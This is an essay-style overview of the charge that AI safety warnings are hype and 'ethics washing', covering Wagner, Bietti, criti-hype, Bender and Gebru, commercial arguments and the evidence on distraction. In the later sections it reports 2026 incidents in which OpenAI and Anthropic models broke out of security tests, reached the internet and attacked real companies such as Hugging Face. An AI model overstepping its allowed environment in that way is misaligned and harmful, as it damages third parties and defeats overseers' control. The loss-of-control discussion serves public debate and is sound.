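# The charge that AI safety talk is hype and ethics washing

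## Ethics washing and criti-hype: where the charge comes from

Critics who call AI safety talk hype and ethics washing say that when AI companies, and some researchers in and around them, warn about superhuman AI, the warnings work as advertising. According to these critics, the warnings make the product look powerful, draw attention from damage that AI systems already do, and help companies avoid binding law. Serazio (2026) made the commercial part of this charge in Fortune magazine, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. The best-known academic advocates of the charge are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender.

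In this dispute, "AI ethics" means research and advocacy focused on the harms AI systems do now, such as bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and environmental damage. Two of the field's main conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), first met in February 2018, as Ben Green notes in his introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of the Journal of Social Computing. "AI safety" means research and advocacy focused on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control, above all with very capable systems. Some safety researchers work at the companies that build such systems, and others at nonprofits such as the Future of Life Institute, whose 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, produced 23 principles for AI. Much of their concern is about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or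 a permanent loss of human control.

Critics used the terms "ethics washing" and "criti-hype" before they applied them to AI safety talk. "Ethics washing" is using ethical talk to replace binding rules or fend them off. "Criti-hype" is criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology's power and calls that power a danger.

### Ethics as the new self-regulation

By 2018 companies, governments and institutes were publishing ethical principles for AI at a quickening pace. Green cites a count of 36 prominent documents, 2 from 2014 and 16 from 2018. The legal and policy scholar Ben Wagner responded with a five-page "provocation", *Ethics as an escape from regulation. From “ethics-washing” to ethics-shopping?* (Wagner 2018). He observed that policymakers agreed that something must be done about technology but could not agree on what. Ethics then looked like a concrete policy option that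 was softer than legislation and gave structure and meaning to the self-regulation companies already practised. In such a world, he wrote, "'ethics' is the new 'industry self-regulation.'" He granted that this was unfair to the many people who think hard about ethical frameworks, and said he was objecting to the political use others made of their work.

Wagner's corporate example is a conference panel where a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, repeatedly stressed how ethically the company acted. A British hospital trust had shared the health data of 1.6 million people with DeepMind without a legal basis. By his account, the speaker took no responsibility for this and blamed the British government.

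The regulator's findings complicate Wagner's example. The UK Information Commissioner ruled in July 2017 that the hospital trust, the Royal Free, had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act when it supplied the records to test a detection system for acute kidney injury, according to the announcement in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017). DeepMind stressed that it had acted only as a "data processor" on the trust's instructions, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that an independent review had cleared the company of breaking the law. There is therefore good evidence that the legal basis was missing, but not that DeepMind broke the law. Wagner also names neither the speaker nor the conference. The example still serves his purpose, because someone raised a legal problem and a company ethicist answered by vouching for the company's character.

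Wagner's stronger example was the European Commission, which had announced that it would base its AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why it did not simply call for those rights to be implemented in digital technology. People can go to court over a fundamental right, but they have no legal recourse if a company declines to follow a guideline derived from it. Wagner called the result "potential fundamental rights". The Commission did threaten stricter regulation, but it did not specify what would trigger a future law or what the law would contain. Companies would therefore have to violate the guidelines often and publicly before the Commission acted. To show the absurdity of this, Wagner asked whether people who believed in the guidelines should start violating them.

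The Commission also meant to build on a second list of principles, from its advisory body, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. Like the Charter, that list included human dignity, but it added sustainability and left out freedom of assembly and cultural rights. When there are many such lists, a company can go "ethics shopping" by picking the one that constrains it least. Wagner took the term from the European Group, which had warned that a patchwork of regulation would lead to the practice.

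To tell serious commitments from empty ones he proposed a test. An approach to technology counts as "thick" rather than "thin", whether it speaks of ethics or of human rights, only if it meets at least six criteria:

1. It engages all relevant outside stakeholders early and regularly.
2. It has a mechanism for independent external oversight, though not necessarily a public one.
3. It makes its decision procedures transparent, including the reasons for decisions.
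4. It works from a stable, non-arbitrary list of standards and can plausibly justify choosing those values and rights over others.
5. It does not let ethics substitute for fundamental rights or human rights.
6. It states clearly how its commitments relate to existing law, and in particular what happens when the two conflict.

Wagner judged that DeepMind and the Commission both fell short on many of the six criteria, though he didn't score either criterion by criterion. He cited the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as proof that Europe could do better. The list includes no penalty for breaking a promise, so an initiative could meet all six criteria without attaching any consequence to doing so.

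### How the term spread

Wagner's first endnote credits the term "ethics washing" to the internet-law scholar Chris Marsden, who spoke at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. The phrase is at least two years older. *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation* (Delacroix and Wagner, 2021) cites a 2016 report on Facebook's ethics work by the consultancy Castlebridge, with the phrase in its title.

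The philosopher Thomas Metzinger brought the term to a wider public in April 2019. He was one of the 52 members of the expert group that had spent nine months on the Commission's guidelines. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the result a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text on the subject in the world. He charged that "industry organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time". *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) later defined the term similarly, as companies adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid costly regulation. On this reading, vague ethics codes help the companies that write them, because a debate about the conduct of individual engineers leaves out profit and power.

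Wagner's 2018 chapter criticised ethics talk and did not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. A year later, some of the people making the accusation took those dangers seriously. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, two members of the expert group threatened to withdraw if the guidelines kept their passage on long-term risks, and the softened text that was published reduced the subject to a footnote stating that many experts considered such risks unrealistic. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who writes about existential risk and had worked with Metzinger on text for the guidelines, endorsed the charge of "ethical white-washing" the day after publication, according to his blog (Häggström 2019).

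Critics gradually extended the accusation to AI safety. Green's survey of ethics initiatives in the technology industry includes OpenAI, which Elon Musk and Sam Altman created in 2015 to mitigate an "existential threat" from AI. Delacroix and Wagner went further and called fear of artificial general intelligence a distraction. They wrote that policymakers seemed more concerned about such a system taking over the world than about machine learning in criminal justice. Their evidence was thin. For the takeover worry, they cited a 2014 BBC report about Stephen Hawking, a physicist, which cannot show what concerned policymakers. Wagner had made the argument about ethics alone three years earlier.

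### The reply: "ethics bashing"

The main objection to the ethics-washing critique came from the legal scholar Elettra Bietti, who shared the critics' dislike of corporate ethics boards. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), she argued that critics had begun to treat moral philosophy itself as a public relations device, a habit she called "ethics bashing". As an example of the mood, she recalled that the human rights expert Philip Alston had joked at a 2018 conference about wanting to "strangle ethics".

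In the longer version of her article, in *Technology Ethics in Action*, Bietti describes three mistakes that critics make. Some separate ethics from law, although writing, interpreting and applying a statute all require moral judgments. Some confuse ethics with self-interested politics because companies use the word to serve their own interests. Others set "ethics" against "justice", although a concern with structural inequality is a moral concern. A critic who calls an ethics council a sham is making a moral judgment and needs moral reasons to defend it.

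Bietti also criticizes the companies, arguing that morality, taken seriously, is incompatible with extensive self-regulation and "requires effective laws and robust external checks". Google's experience in 2019 illustrates her concern. The company announced an external advisory council on AI, 2,556 of its workers signed a petition against one of the members, and Google withdrew it about a week after the announcement. Bietti thought a more diverse membership would not have settled whether such a board could constrain decisions that Google makes for profit.

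Bietti's criticism applies only partly to Wagner. His chapter treats ethics as distinct from law and human rights, which is the kind of separation Bietti rejects, but it concludes that ethics suffers when people treat it as an alternative to regulation. Bietti and Wagner agree that enforceable rules are needed and differ mainly on how to describe what the companies are abusing.

By 2021 Wagner had moved closer to her. With the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix he argued that ethics should be regulation's "critical best friend", and that it is a mistake to see the two as rivals for the same territory. Delacroix and Wagner took British medicine as their model. Under the Bolam test, a court does not find a doctor negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did. Critics say the courts are abdicating their role by letting doctors judge doctors. Delacroix and Wagner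 reply that professional standards can deserve some deference when laypeople help to shape them and when professional bodies turn them into real duties. Until 1995 the General Medical Council's guidance mostly listed misbehaviour for which doctors could lose their registration, while later guidance set out what good practice requires.

Computing has nothing comparable. The ACM, the main association of computer scientists, advises in its code of ethics that violations be treated as inconsistent with membership, but it is unclear whether the association would expel anyone. Delacroix and Wagner want sanctions of that kind, which the six criteria lacked, and they want the state to step in where a profession will not impose them. They like the principle of a 2019 Quebec bill that would have put much of computing under engineers' licensing rules, but they find its scope far too wide. They think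 requiring a licence for a few high-risk uses, such as data-driven political campaigning, would be a better start.

### Criti-hype

The other source of the charge is the study of technology rather than law. In 2021 Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech introduced the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", and in 2022 he published *Hype is a weaponized form of optimism*. Criti-hype accepts the optimist's estimate of what a technology can do but calls it bad instead of good. For example, a company says that its software can read minds, and a critic replies that mind-reading software would be a nightmare. Both have told the public that the software reads minds, and the critic may be more persuasive, since critics seem to have no reason to flatter the company.

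In a 2024 essay, which the education researcher Neil Selwyn summarises in *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel scolded progressive academics like himself for chasing "barely existing" technologies while the people they claim to care about suffer from ordinary ones. Academics have an incentive to do this, because hyped topics bring citations, book contracts and grants. Selwyn sees the same habit in his own field, where critics of educational technology write about emotion-detecting cameras and brainwave headbands that hardly any school uses, while students and teachers struggle with bad software and failing platforms. Vinsel advises starting with documented suffering and working back to the technology involved. Selwyn accepts that somebody should watch for emerging technologies, but he doubts that scathing articles are why such products fail to arrive.

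Writers often describe the fault as a preference for "wishful worries" over "actual agonies". Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, attributes the contrast to the historian David Brock, among others, and applies it to "Impossible AI", his term for systems sold for tasks that no system could perform. His clearest example is emotion recognition, which vendors claim can infer what people feel from their faces. The claim rests on the theory that each emotion has a uniform outward expression, and psychologists have repeatedly found evidence against that theory.

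In 2021 the US senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use emotion recognition to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. Sharma argues that lawmakers who took this worry at face value might ban the technology at protests but still let employers use it to screen applicants and police use it in other investigations. Sellers could also cite the senator's warning as evidence that the product works.

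The first draft of the EU's AI Act, the binding law that Wagner had found missing in 2018, required users of emotion recognition only to notify the people concerned and observe extra data protections. Early debate focused on mass emotional manipulation, a wishful worry in Sharma's terms. A coalition of civil society groups in Europe argued instead that the technology was pseudoscience and that regulating it lightly would lend it legitimacy. The final Act of 2024 banned emotion recognition in workplaces and education, with an exemption for detecting and investigating crime.

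Sharma presents this as a model for American advocates, and it does show that a campaign can win a ban without exaggerating a product's power. But the same groups also made arguments about rights, so the ban doesn't prove that the pseudoscience argument was what persuaded legislators. The exemption suggests that this argument only partly convinced them, since software that cannot read emotions in an office cannot read them in a police station either.

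### A word for critics becomes a word for companies

By autumn 2026, writers had shifted the term "criti-hype" to the AI industry's warnings about its own products. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and warned that a superintelligence could escape human control and cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at the company, put the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), quoted Vinsel's definition and applied it to an industry that says its own product might wipe out humanity.

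On 8 October Ioan Marc Jones (2026) redefined criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech" in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull The Plug. He still calls the existential danger "very real" and mentions AI-built bioweapons, but he complains that round numbers and constant exaggeration leave the public unable to judge the threat.

The change alters what an accuser has to prove. Vinsel's critic is an outsider who has believed too much, and the accuser can expose the error by checking whether the product works. Jones's speaker has something to sell, and "to promote" is a claim about the speaker's purpose, which the accuser must also prove. That claim fits an executive better than it fits Coxon, who had just left. Seymour avoids the difficulty by granting that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He argues that a technology powerful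 enough to destroy everyone also sounds worth an enormous investment, which can be true even when the warning is honest.

Critics of hype also disagree about how much accuracy matters. Sharma wants advocates to ask first whether a system works. Chowdhary, Zhang and Green set that question aside in *Deconstructing AI Hype* (2026). They object to hype because it concentrates power in the AI industry, speeds the spread of AI and weakens democratic control over its direction. They recommend organised opposition over better technical literacy. Their objection would still hold if the technology proved as powerful as its makers say, but Vinsel's would not, because a warning about a power that exists is not hype.

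Ethics washing and criti-hype also call for different evidence. Ethics washing is the charge that moral talk replaces law, so the evidence would be rules that are late, weak or never passed. Criti-hype is the charge that alarm makes the product seem more powerful than it is, and the evidence for that would be what people come to believe about AI and what they then buy or fund. A company can do either without the other. A bland statement on fairness may delay a law without making anyone think the product is all-powerful. A warning of extinction may impress investors while also giving legislators a reason to act, which ethics washing is supposed to prevent.

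## The case that warnings about AI help to sell it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than a thousand researchers and technology leaders signed, including Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, which argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, assemble likely sequences of words without understanding them. The four distanced themselves from the letter within days. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and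 AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

Critics have since built several arguments on that objection. Some could be right even if others are wrong, and critics differ on which ones they accept.

### Danger as a measure of power

The commercial argument, at its simplest, is that a product that could end the world must be very powerful, and a very powerful product is worth buying and investing in. The 2023 statement contained only part of this argument. In the passage that Axbom (2023) quoted, the four wrote that talk of utopia or apocalypse "inflates the capabilities of automated systems" and lures people into trusting ChatGPT's output uncritically, but they did not mention sales.

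The journalist Brian Merchant wrote in the Los Angeles Times that a company need not worry about scaring off customers when it is selling "the fearsome power that your service promises". Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, which quotes him, compares this with the earlier alarm over Facebook. Some people blamed Brexit and Donald Trump's 2016 victory on Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data to target voters. The writer Joseph Bernstein pointed out that their alarm supported Facebook's sales pitch, since an advertisement that can swing an election can presumably also sell shoes.

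The people selling AI soon issued a warning of their own. On 30 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined more than 350 others in signing a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023).

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, made the fullest version of the commercial argument in October 2026. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had written when he left Anthropic that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio said it could be both alarm and advertising, "intentional or not", and could appeal to both investors and customers. Investors who put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, he argued, need to believe they are paying for the most powerful technology in history. Customers need to believe AI is good enough to let into every part of their lives, and if it can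 wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails".

Serazio's evidence is weaker than his logic. He notes that the pause letter came before most of the investment, which shows that the warnings did not scare investors away, but they may have had other reasons to invest. Richard Seymour's remark in Jacobin that extinction talk has not hurt business has the same weakness. Serazio also examined more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he reports include entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies advertise help with book clubs, fan letters and eulogies. Their advertising seems to sell convenience, so warnings of extinction more plausibly influence investors, governments and the press than people choosing a chatbot.

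Most industries do not advertise their products by warning that they are dangerous. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagines Ford publishing a glossy report that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport means to show how absurd the AI companies' warnings are, but a warning that AI might escape human control could still help to sell it, because it implies extraordinary ability, whereas a truck fire is only a defect.

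Gebru made the same distinction on 1 October 2026, after winning a Right Livelihood Award for her work on the industry's harms and hype. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that Musk, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". Her version of the argument implies that, if warnings are a form of marketing, companies should be more willing to talk about dangers that make their systems seem powerful than about dangers that make them seem poorly built.

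A warning can also advertise one company over its rivals. People often ask why anyone would build a machine that they think has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Seymour answers that the risk is the justification, because if conscientious people do not build it with proper constraints, worse people will. Gebru described the same reasoning to the journalist Gil Duran (2026) in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*. She said the warnings carry a "coded message" that AI will bring utopia if "we, the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

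Gebru connected the warnings about AI to the share offerings that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning and the defence contracts they wanted. She then said the companies were using the warnings as an excuse not to go public. The motive she alleges explains very little, because it fits equally well whether the companies sell shares or not.

### Doomers and boosters

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "doomers", who expect powerful AI to bring catastrophe, and "boosters", who expect it to bring abundance, are two sides of the same coin. Both groups, they write in chapter six, believe that the development of AI is inevitable, that the result will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will do good in the end "if we play our cards right". Bender and Hanna still held this view in autumn 2026, when they and the journalist Decca Muldowney reprinted the passage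 for anxious readers in a newsletter, *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, where they complained of a "Doomerist tempest".

On this account, an argument between a doomer and a booster is good publicity for AI. Both agree that the technology works and is coming, so listeners never hear that it might work badly or that people might decline to build it.

The description fits the heads of the AI companies, who warn of disaster and keep building, but it fits the signers of the pause letter less well. They did describe a possible future with AI as "flourishing", a word the *Stochastic Parrots* group criticized, but people who ask laboratories to stop do not think the next step is inevitable.

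The coin image reflects a more basic doubt about whether "AI" names anything at all. Bender (2026) writes in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* that the term began as marketing. John McCarthy and three colleagues needed a label for their 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College that would group unrelated problems, appeal to a funder, and distinguish their work from Norbert Wiener's rival field of cybernetics. Bender argues that the label still serves these purposes. Using one term for programs that fold proteins, play chess and translate creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly, although engineers built each system for a separate task.

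Her history also shows that hype can backfire. Researchers overpromised, critical reports appeared in the United States in 1966 and in Britain in 1973, and funders cut their support. Her point about separate systems is right for the protein and chess programs but much less convincing for the general-purpose models of 2026, since a single model can translate, write software and prove theorems.

Bender and Hanna also wrote in 2025 that the evidence for the doomers' scenarios was thin, "we'd say even nonexistent". They reprinted that sentence too in September 2026, after an incident at OpenAI that they had to address.

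### Who is responsible when a model "goes rogue"

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models broke into the systems surrounding the test, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and datasets. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it learned who was responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but observers told Booth it was the first real case of loss of control, which safety researchers had long feared.

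Bender and her co-authors reject that description. They recommend an essay by Eryk Salvaggio, "Models Don't Go Rogue", which they say dispels the idea that OpenAI's models "escaped containment". The same principle appears in the 2023 statement, where the four objected that language which makes software sound human "misattributes agency" and wrote that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders".

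Fortune (2026) explained how the excuse works. Journalists and companies write that models "escape" like prisoners and "hallucinate" where ordinary software would malfunction. If the public comes to believe that models act on their own, it loses sight of the responsibility of the people who built them. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told the magazine that phrases such as "going rogue" make the challenge of control "much harder than it already is". Seth objects to the wording but, unlike Bender and Hanna, accepts that control is a real problem.

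Seymour gives the complaint about language a philosophical basis. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. When researchers say that a model has a goal, they are describing a regularity in its output because the description helps them predict it. People who fear a takeover, he says, mistake this description for a real cause that can produce further goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gathering resources, and he thinks criti-hype depends on this mistake.

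He may be right that the models have no goals, but this matters less than he thinks, because Hugging Face had to clean up the same intrusion either way. His argument does affect who is to blame, since the manufacturer of a thermostat that burns down a house is responsible for the fire.

Blame matters to Gebru because, as she told Democracy Now!, the companies' leaders lobby for self-regulation so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She calls the result regulatory capture. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, by the legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026), likewise treats the "rogue" story as self-serving hype that points regulators at the wrong fixes.

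The company could also gain from the story in another way. According to Bender and colleagues, Altman claimed after the incident that humanity had already entered the "Singularity", the supposed point at which machines improve faster than people can follow. If so, he used a security failure at his own company as evidence of how advanced its products were. This is the critics' best single example, because the failure and the boast came from the same company within weeks.

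People can describe a loss of control and still hold the makers responsible. In the headline of Booth's article, it is OpenAI that lost control, and the experts he interviewed pointed to major gaps in safety, security and monitoring. Readers learn both that the model did something nobody intended and that the company should have prevented it.

### What talk of extinction leaves out

The *Stochastic Parrots* group also objected in 2023 that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves" with an imagined utopia or apocalypse while people and corporations do damage with existing systems. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* endorsed the statement and suggested starting from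 the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, whose five principles would need real enforcement power.

Later that year, Bender and Hanna listed AI's harms in Scientific American. Police had arrested the wrong people because of AI tools. Deepfake pornography and software that helps employers underpay workers were already on the market. Automated systems discriminated in housing, criminal justice and health care. Bender and Hanna called these harms "the real threat of artificial intelligence" and described AI's power to wipe out humanity as imaginary.

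This argument has two versions. The first is a prediction that the more legislators and journalists think about extinction, the less they will do about wrongful arrests. The 2023 critics asserted this without measuring it, though researchers have since tried to measure it. The second is moral, and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, put it best in a passage in Doug Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She argues that low-paid workers, Black people, women, disabled people and others are at risk now, and that waiting to act until a threat also covers "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the threats to everybody else did not count. Mitchell similarly told Reuters that ignoring active harms was a privilege "some of us don't have".

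Whittaker's point would hold even if the public can worry about both things at once, because it is about who has to be in danger before a danger counts as urgent. A story of Gebru's illustrates this. She told Duran that in 2015 she asked Musk why he feared AI more than climate change, and he answered that climate change would not kill every single human.

Hype may also add to present harms directly. Branko Marcetic argues in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that people who overstate what AI can do have encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready, and have made newcomers more likely to accept its wrong answers. But his charge covers every kind of overstatement, and a promise of better diagnosis seems more likely than a warning about extinction to persuade a hospital to buy AI.

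Some critics of the pause letter did not think safety was a distraction. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* counted safety among the real risks, alongside misinformation and the effect on jobs, but criticized how the letter described these risks.

### Sincere believers can advertise

The headline of Gebru's September 2026 interview with WIRED has her saying that the doom talk is "meant to distract us". That implies intent, but her best-known work on motive describes sincere believers. In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), she and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the race to build artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do any intellectual task, grew out of overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. On this account, their followers hope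 for a future of enhanced "posthumans" spread across space, a hope that Gebru and Torres trace back to twentieth-century eugenics. Torres explained in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that single figures such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom belonged to so many of these movements that naming each one became unmanageable. The marketing argument does not depend on this history, because an extinction warning can attract capital whether the speaker is a longtermist, a cynic or a frightened engineer. Seymour could therefore grant Coxon's good faith without weakening the argument. If anything, the TESCREAL account makes deliberate deception less likely, since people who have believed for decades that a godlike machine is coming have no need to make up the idea for investors.

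Bender and colleagues apply the same reasoning to people with nothing to sell, whom they accuse of spreading the industry's message, not of profiting from it. They complain of policymakers "who should know better" falling for "the narrative of Big Tech". In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a longstanding opponent of corporate power, hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI", and they made it the subject of a podcast episode.

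### Hype as entrenchment

Chowdhary, Zhang and Green define AI hype as speculative stories, led by the industry, that portray AI as "transformative, inevitable, and urgently necessary", and they ask what such stories do for those who tell them. They call the result "entrenchment", by which they mean a stronger industry, more AI everywhere and less public say over it. They set aside whether the stories are accurate, and their argument does not depend on whether the tellers are sincere.

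A warning of extinction fits their definition only in part. It portrays AI as transformative, but it makes AI sound urgently necessary only when someone adds that a responsible company must build it first, the claim that Seymour and Gebru both single out. A plain demand to stop building AI is hardly hype in this sense, even if the person who makes it overestimates the technology.

Chowdhary and her colleagues recommend organised opposition, which means undermining the legitimacy of those who spread hype and building collective power behind other plans for the technology. They offer tactics drawn from existing movements. Critics who take this approach don't have to predict what next year's models will be unable to do, and such predictions have often been wrong. But someone who gives an accurate warning about a dangerous model may also help the industry to entrench itself, and a campaign against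 that person's legitimacy would make the public less likely to heed the warning.

Other writers on the left had been moving toward the same view. Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) calls hype a structural part of an American economy in which venture capital dominates technology. It recalls that Whittaker sidestepped the question when Politico asked her in December 2023 to name the most overhyped trend. Blix and Glimmer are blunter in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, which lists "declaring AI doomerism advertising" among the habits of AI's critics that it finds "dangerously inadequate" at a time when people are losing visas because an AI tool flagged something they said.

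This disagreement matters because it determines what evidence would count against each critic. Bender and Hanna say there is no evidence for the doomers' scenarios, and they respond with mockery, or "ridicule as praxis". Each new demonstration that a model can act outside its makers' control weakens that position, and the break-in at Hugging Face has already made "nonexistent" too strong a word. Serazio allows that the risks may be real, so the same demonstration does not weaken his argument and might even strengthen the pitch he describes. A case in which alarm about AI left the industry with less money, fewer customers or tighter rules would count against Chowdhary, Zhang and Green.

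## Replies, and the evidence on distraction and adoption

A warning about AI can earn money for the company that gives it and still be correct. A vaccine maker that calls a virus deadly will sell more doses if people believe it, and the virus may still be deadly. The speaker's financial interest is a reason to check the warning, but only evidence about AI systems can show whether it is true.

### Who gives the warnings

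Gebru's charge that doom talk is "meant to distract us" is hard to apply to people who left AI companies and then warned against them. Coxon spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI before he resigned in September. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported in *‘They’re playing with our lives’* that he was leaving the industry altogether.

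Others left at about the same time. Joe Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he was moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, endorsed Coxon's post and wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", as quoted in Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*.

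The case of Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in June, is hard to reconcile with the view that fear of extinction crowds out other concerns. In a post that Novara Media quoted, he said he had left over concerns similar to Coxon's. But the fight he describes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* was about present harms. After federal officers shot dead at least two people in January, he objected to Google selling cloud services to the parts of the Department of Homeland Security involved. He then tried to stop Google from signing a deal with the Pentagon, and resigned when he failed.

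On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI laboratories. His letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), accused Altman, Amodei and Hassabis of speaking often about the danger and doing too little about it. Bengio has some stake in the matter because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit building what it considers safe AI. His letter invited readers to join such work and mentioned that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. A frightening letter could help him recruit, but it would hardly help Anthropic or OpenAI.

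Bengio also says that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. The marketing argument does not account for this bias. A researcher with a career in AI has a motive to believe that AI is safe, so self-interest does not always push people towards alarm.

The published estimates also suggest that commercial interest does not explain the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Musk, who sells AI, has gone as high as 20 percent, and Amodei gives a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If commercial interest were driving these numbers, Hinton's should be much lower than the other two. But Amodei's figure covers a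 wider range of outcomes. Nobody can check any of the three estimates, so they are very weak evidence of what will happen, though they are evidence of what these people believe.

### What the systems can do

Gebru wants the companies to talk about "faulty, unreliable systems" instead of superintelligent ones. By late 2026 that contrast no longer worked well, because the same systems were both unreliable and very capable.

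Within about a week of OpenAI's announcement of the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic made a similar announcement about its own models, Huamani reports. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four such intrusions by its Claude models during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that two of OpenAI's newest models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The models ran without their usual safeguards, and no defenders were trying to stop them.

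A model that attacks a real company because it misjudges where it is has a serious fault, but it also needs considerable skill to do the damage. So the critics were right that these systems are unreliable, but they should not have treated this as a reason to doubt the warnings. At least for hacking, the evidence supported the claims of dangerous ability, so they were not hype.

None of this shows that AI will cause human extinction. Breaking into a network falls far short of defeating everyone who would try to stop a takeover, and Coxon's forecast of systems that "can hack anything" goes beyond what the institute tested.

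Critics can still argue that the makers are responsible, since people, not models, set up the tests and the faulty configuration. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating software as human, warns that organisations may overstate how independent AI systems are and so hide the human decisions behind them.

### What people worry about after reading of extinction

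If warnings about extinction distract from AI's immediate harms, people who hear them should care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants, each of whom took part only once. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

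Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short lead texts, with each group reading about either existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

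The table gives the average difference in ratings between people who read the existential headlines and people who read nothing. An asterisk marks a difference that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. A dash means the article reports no figure.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
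| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
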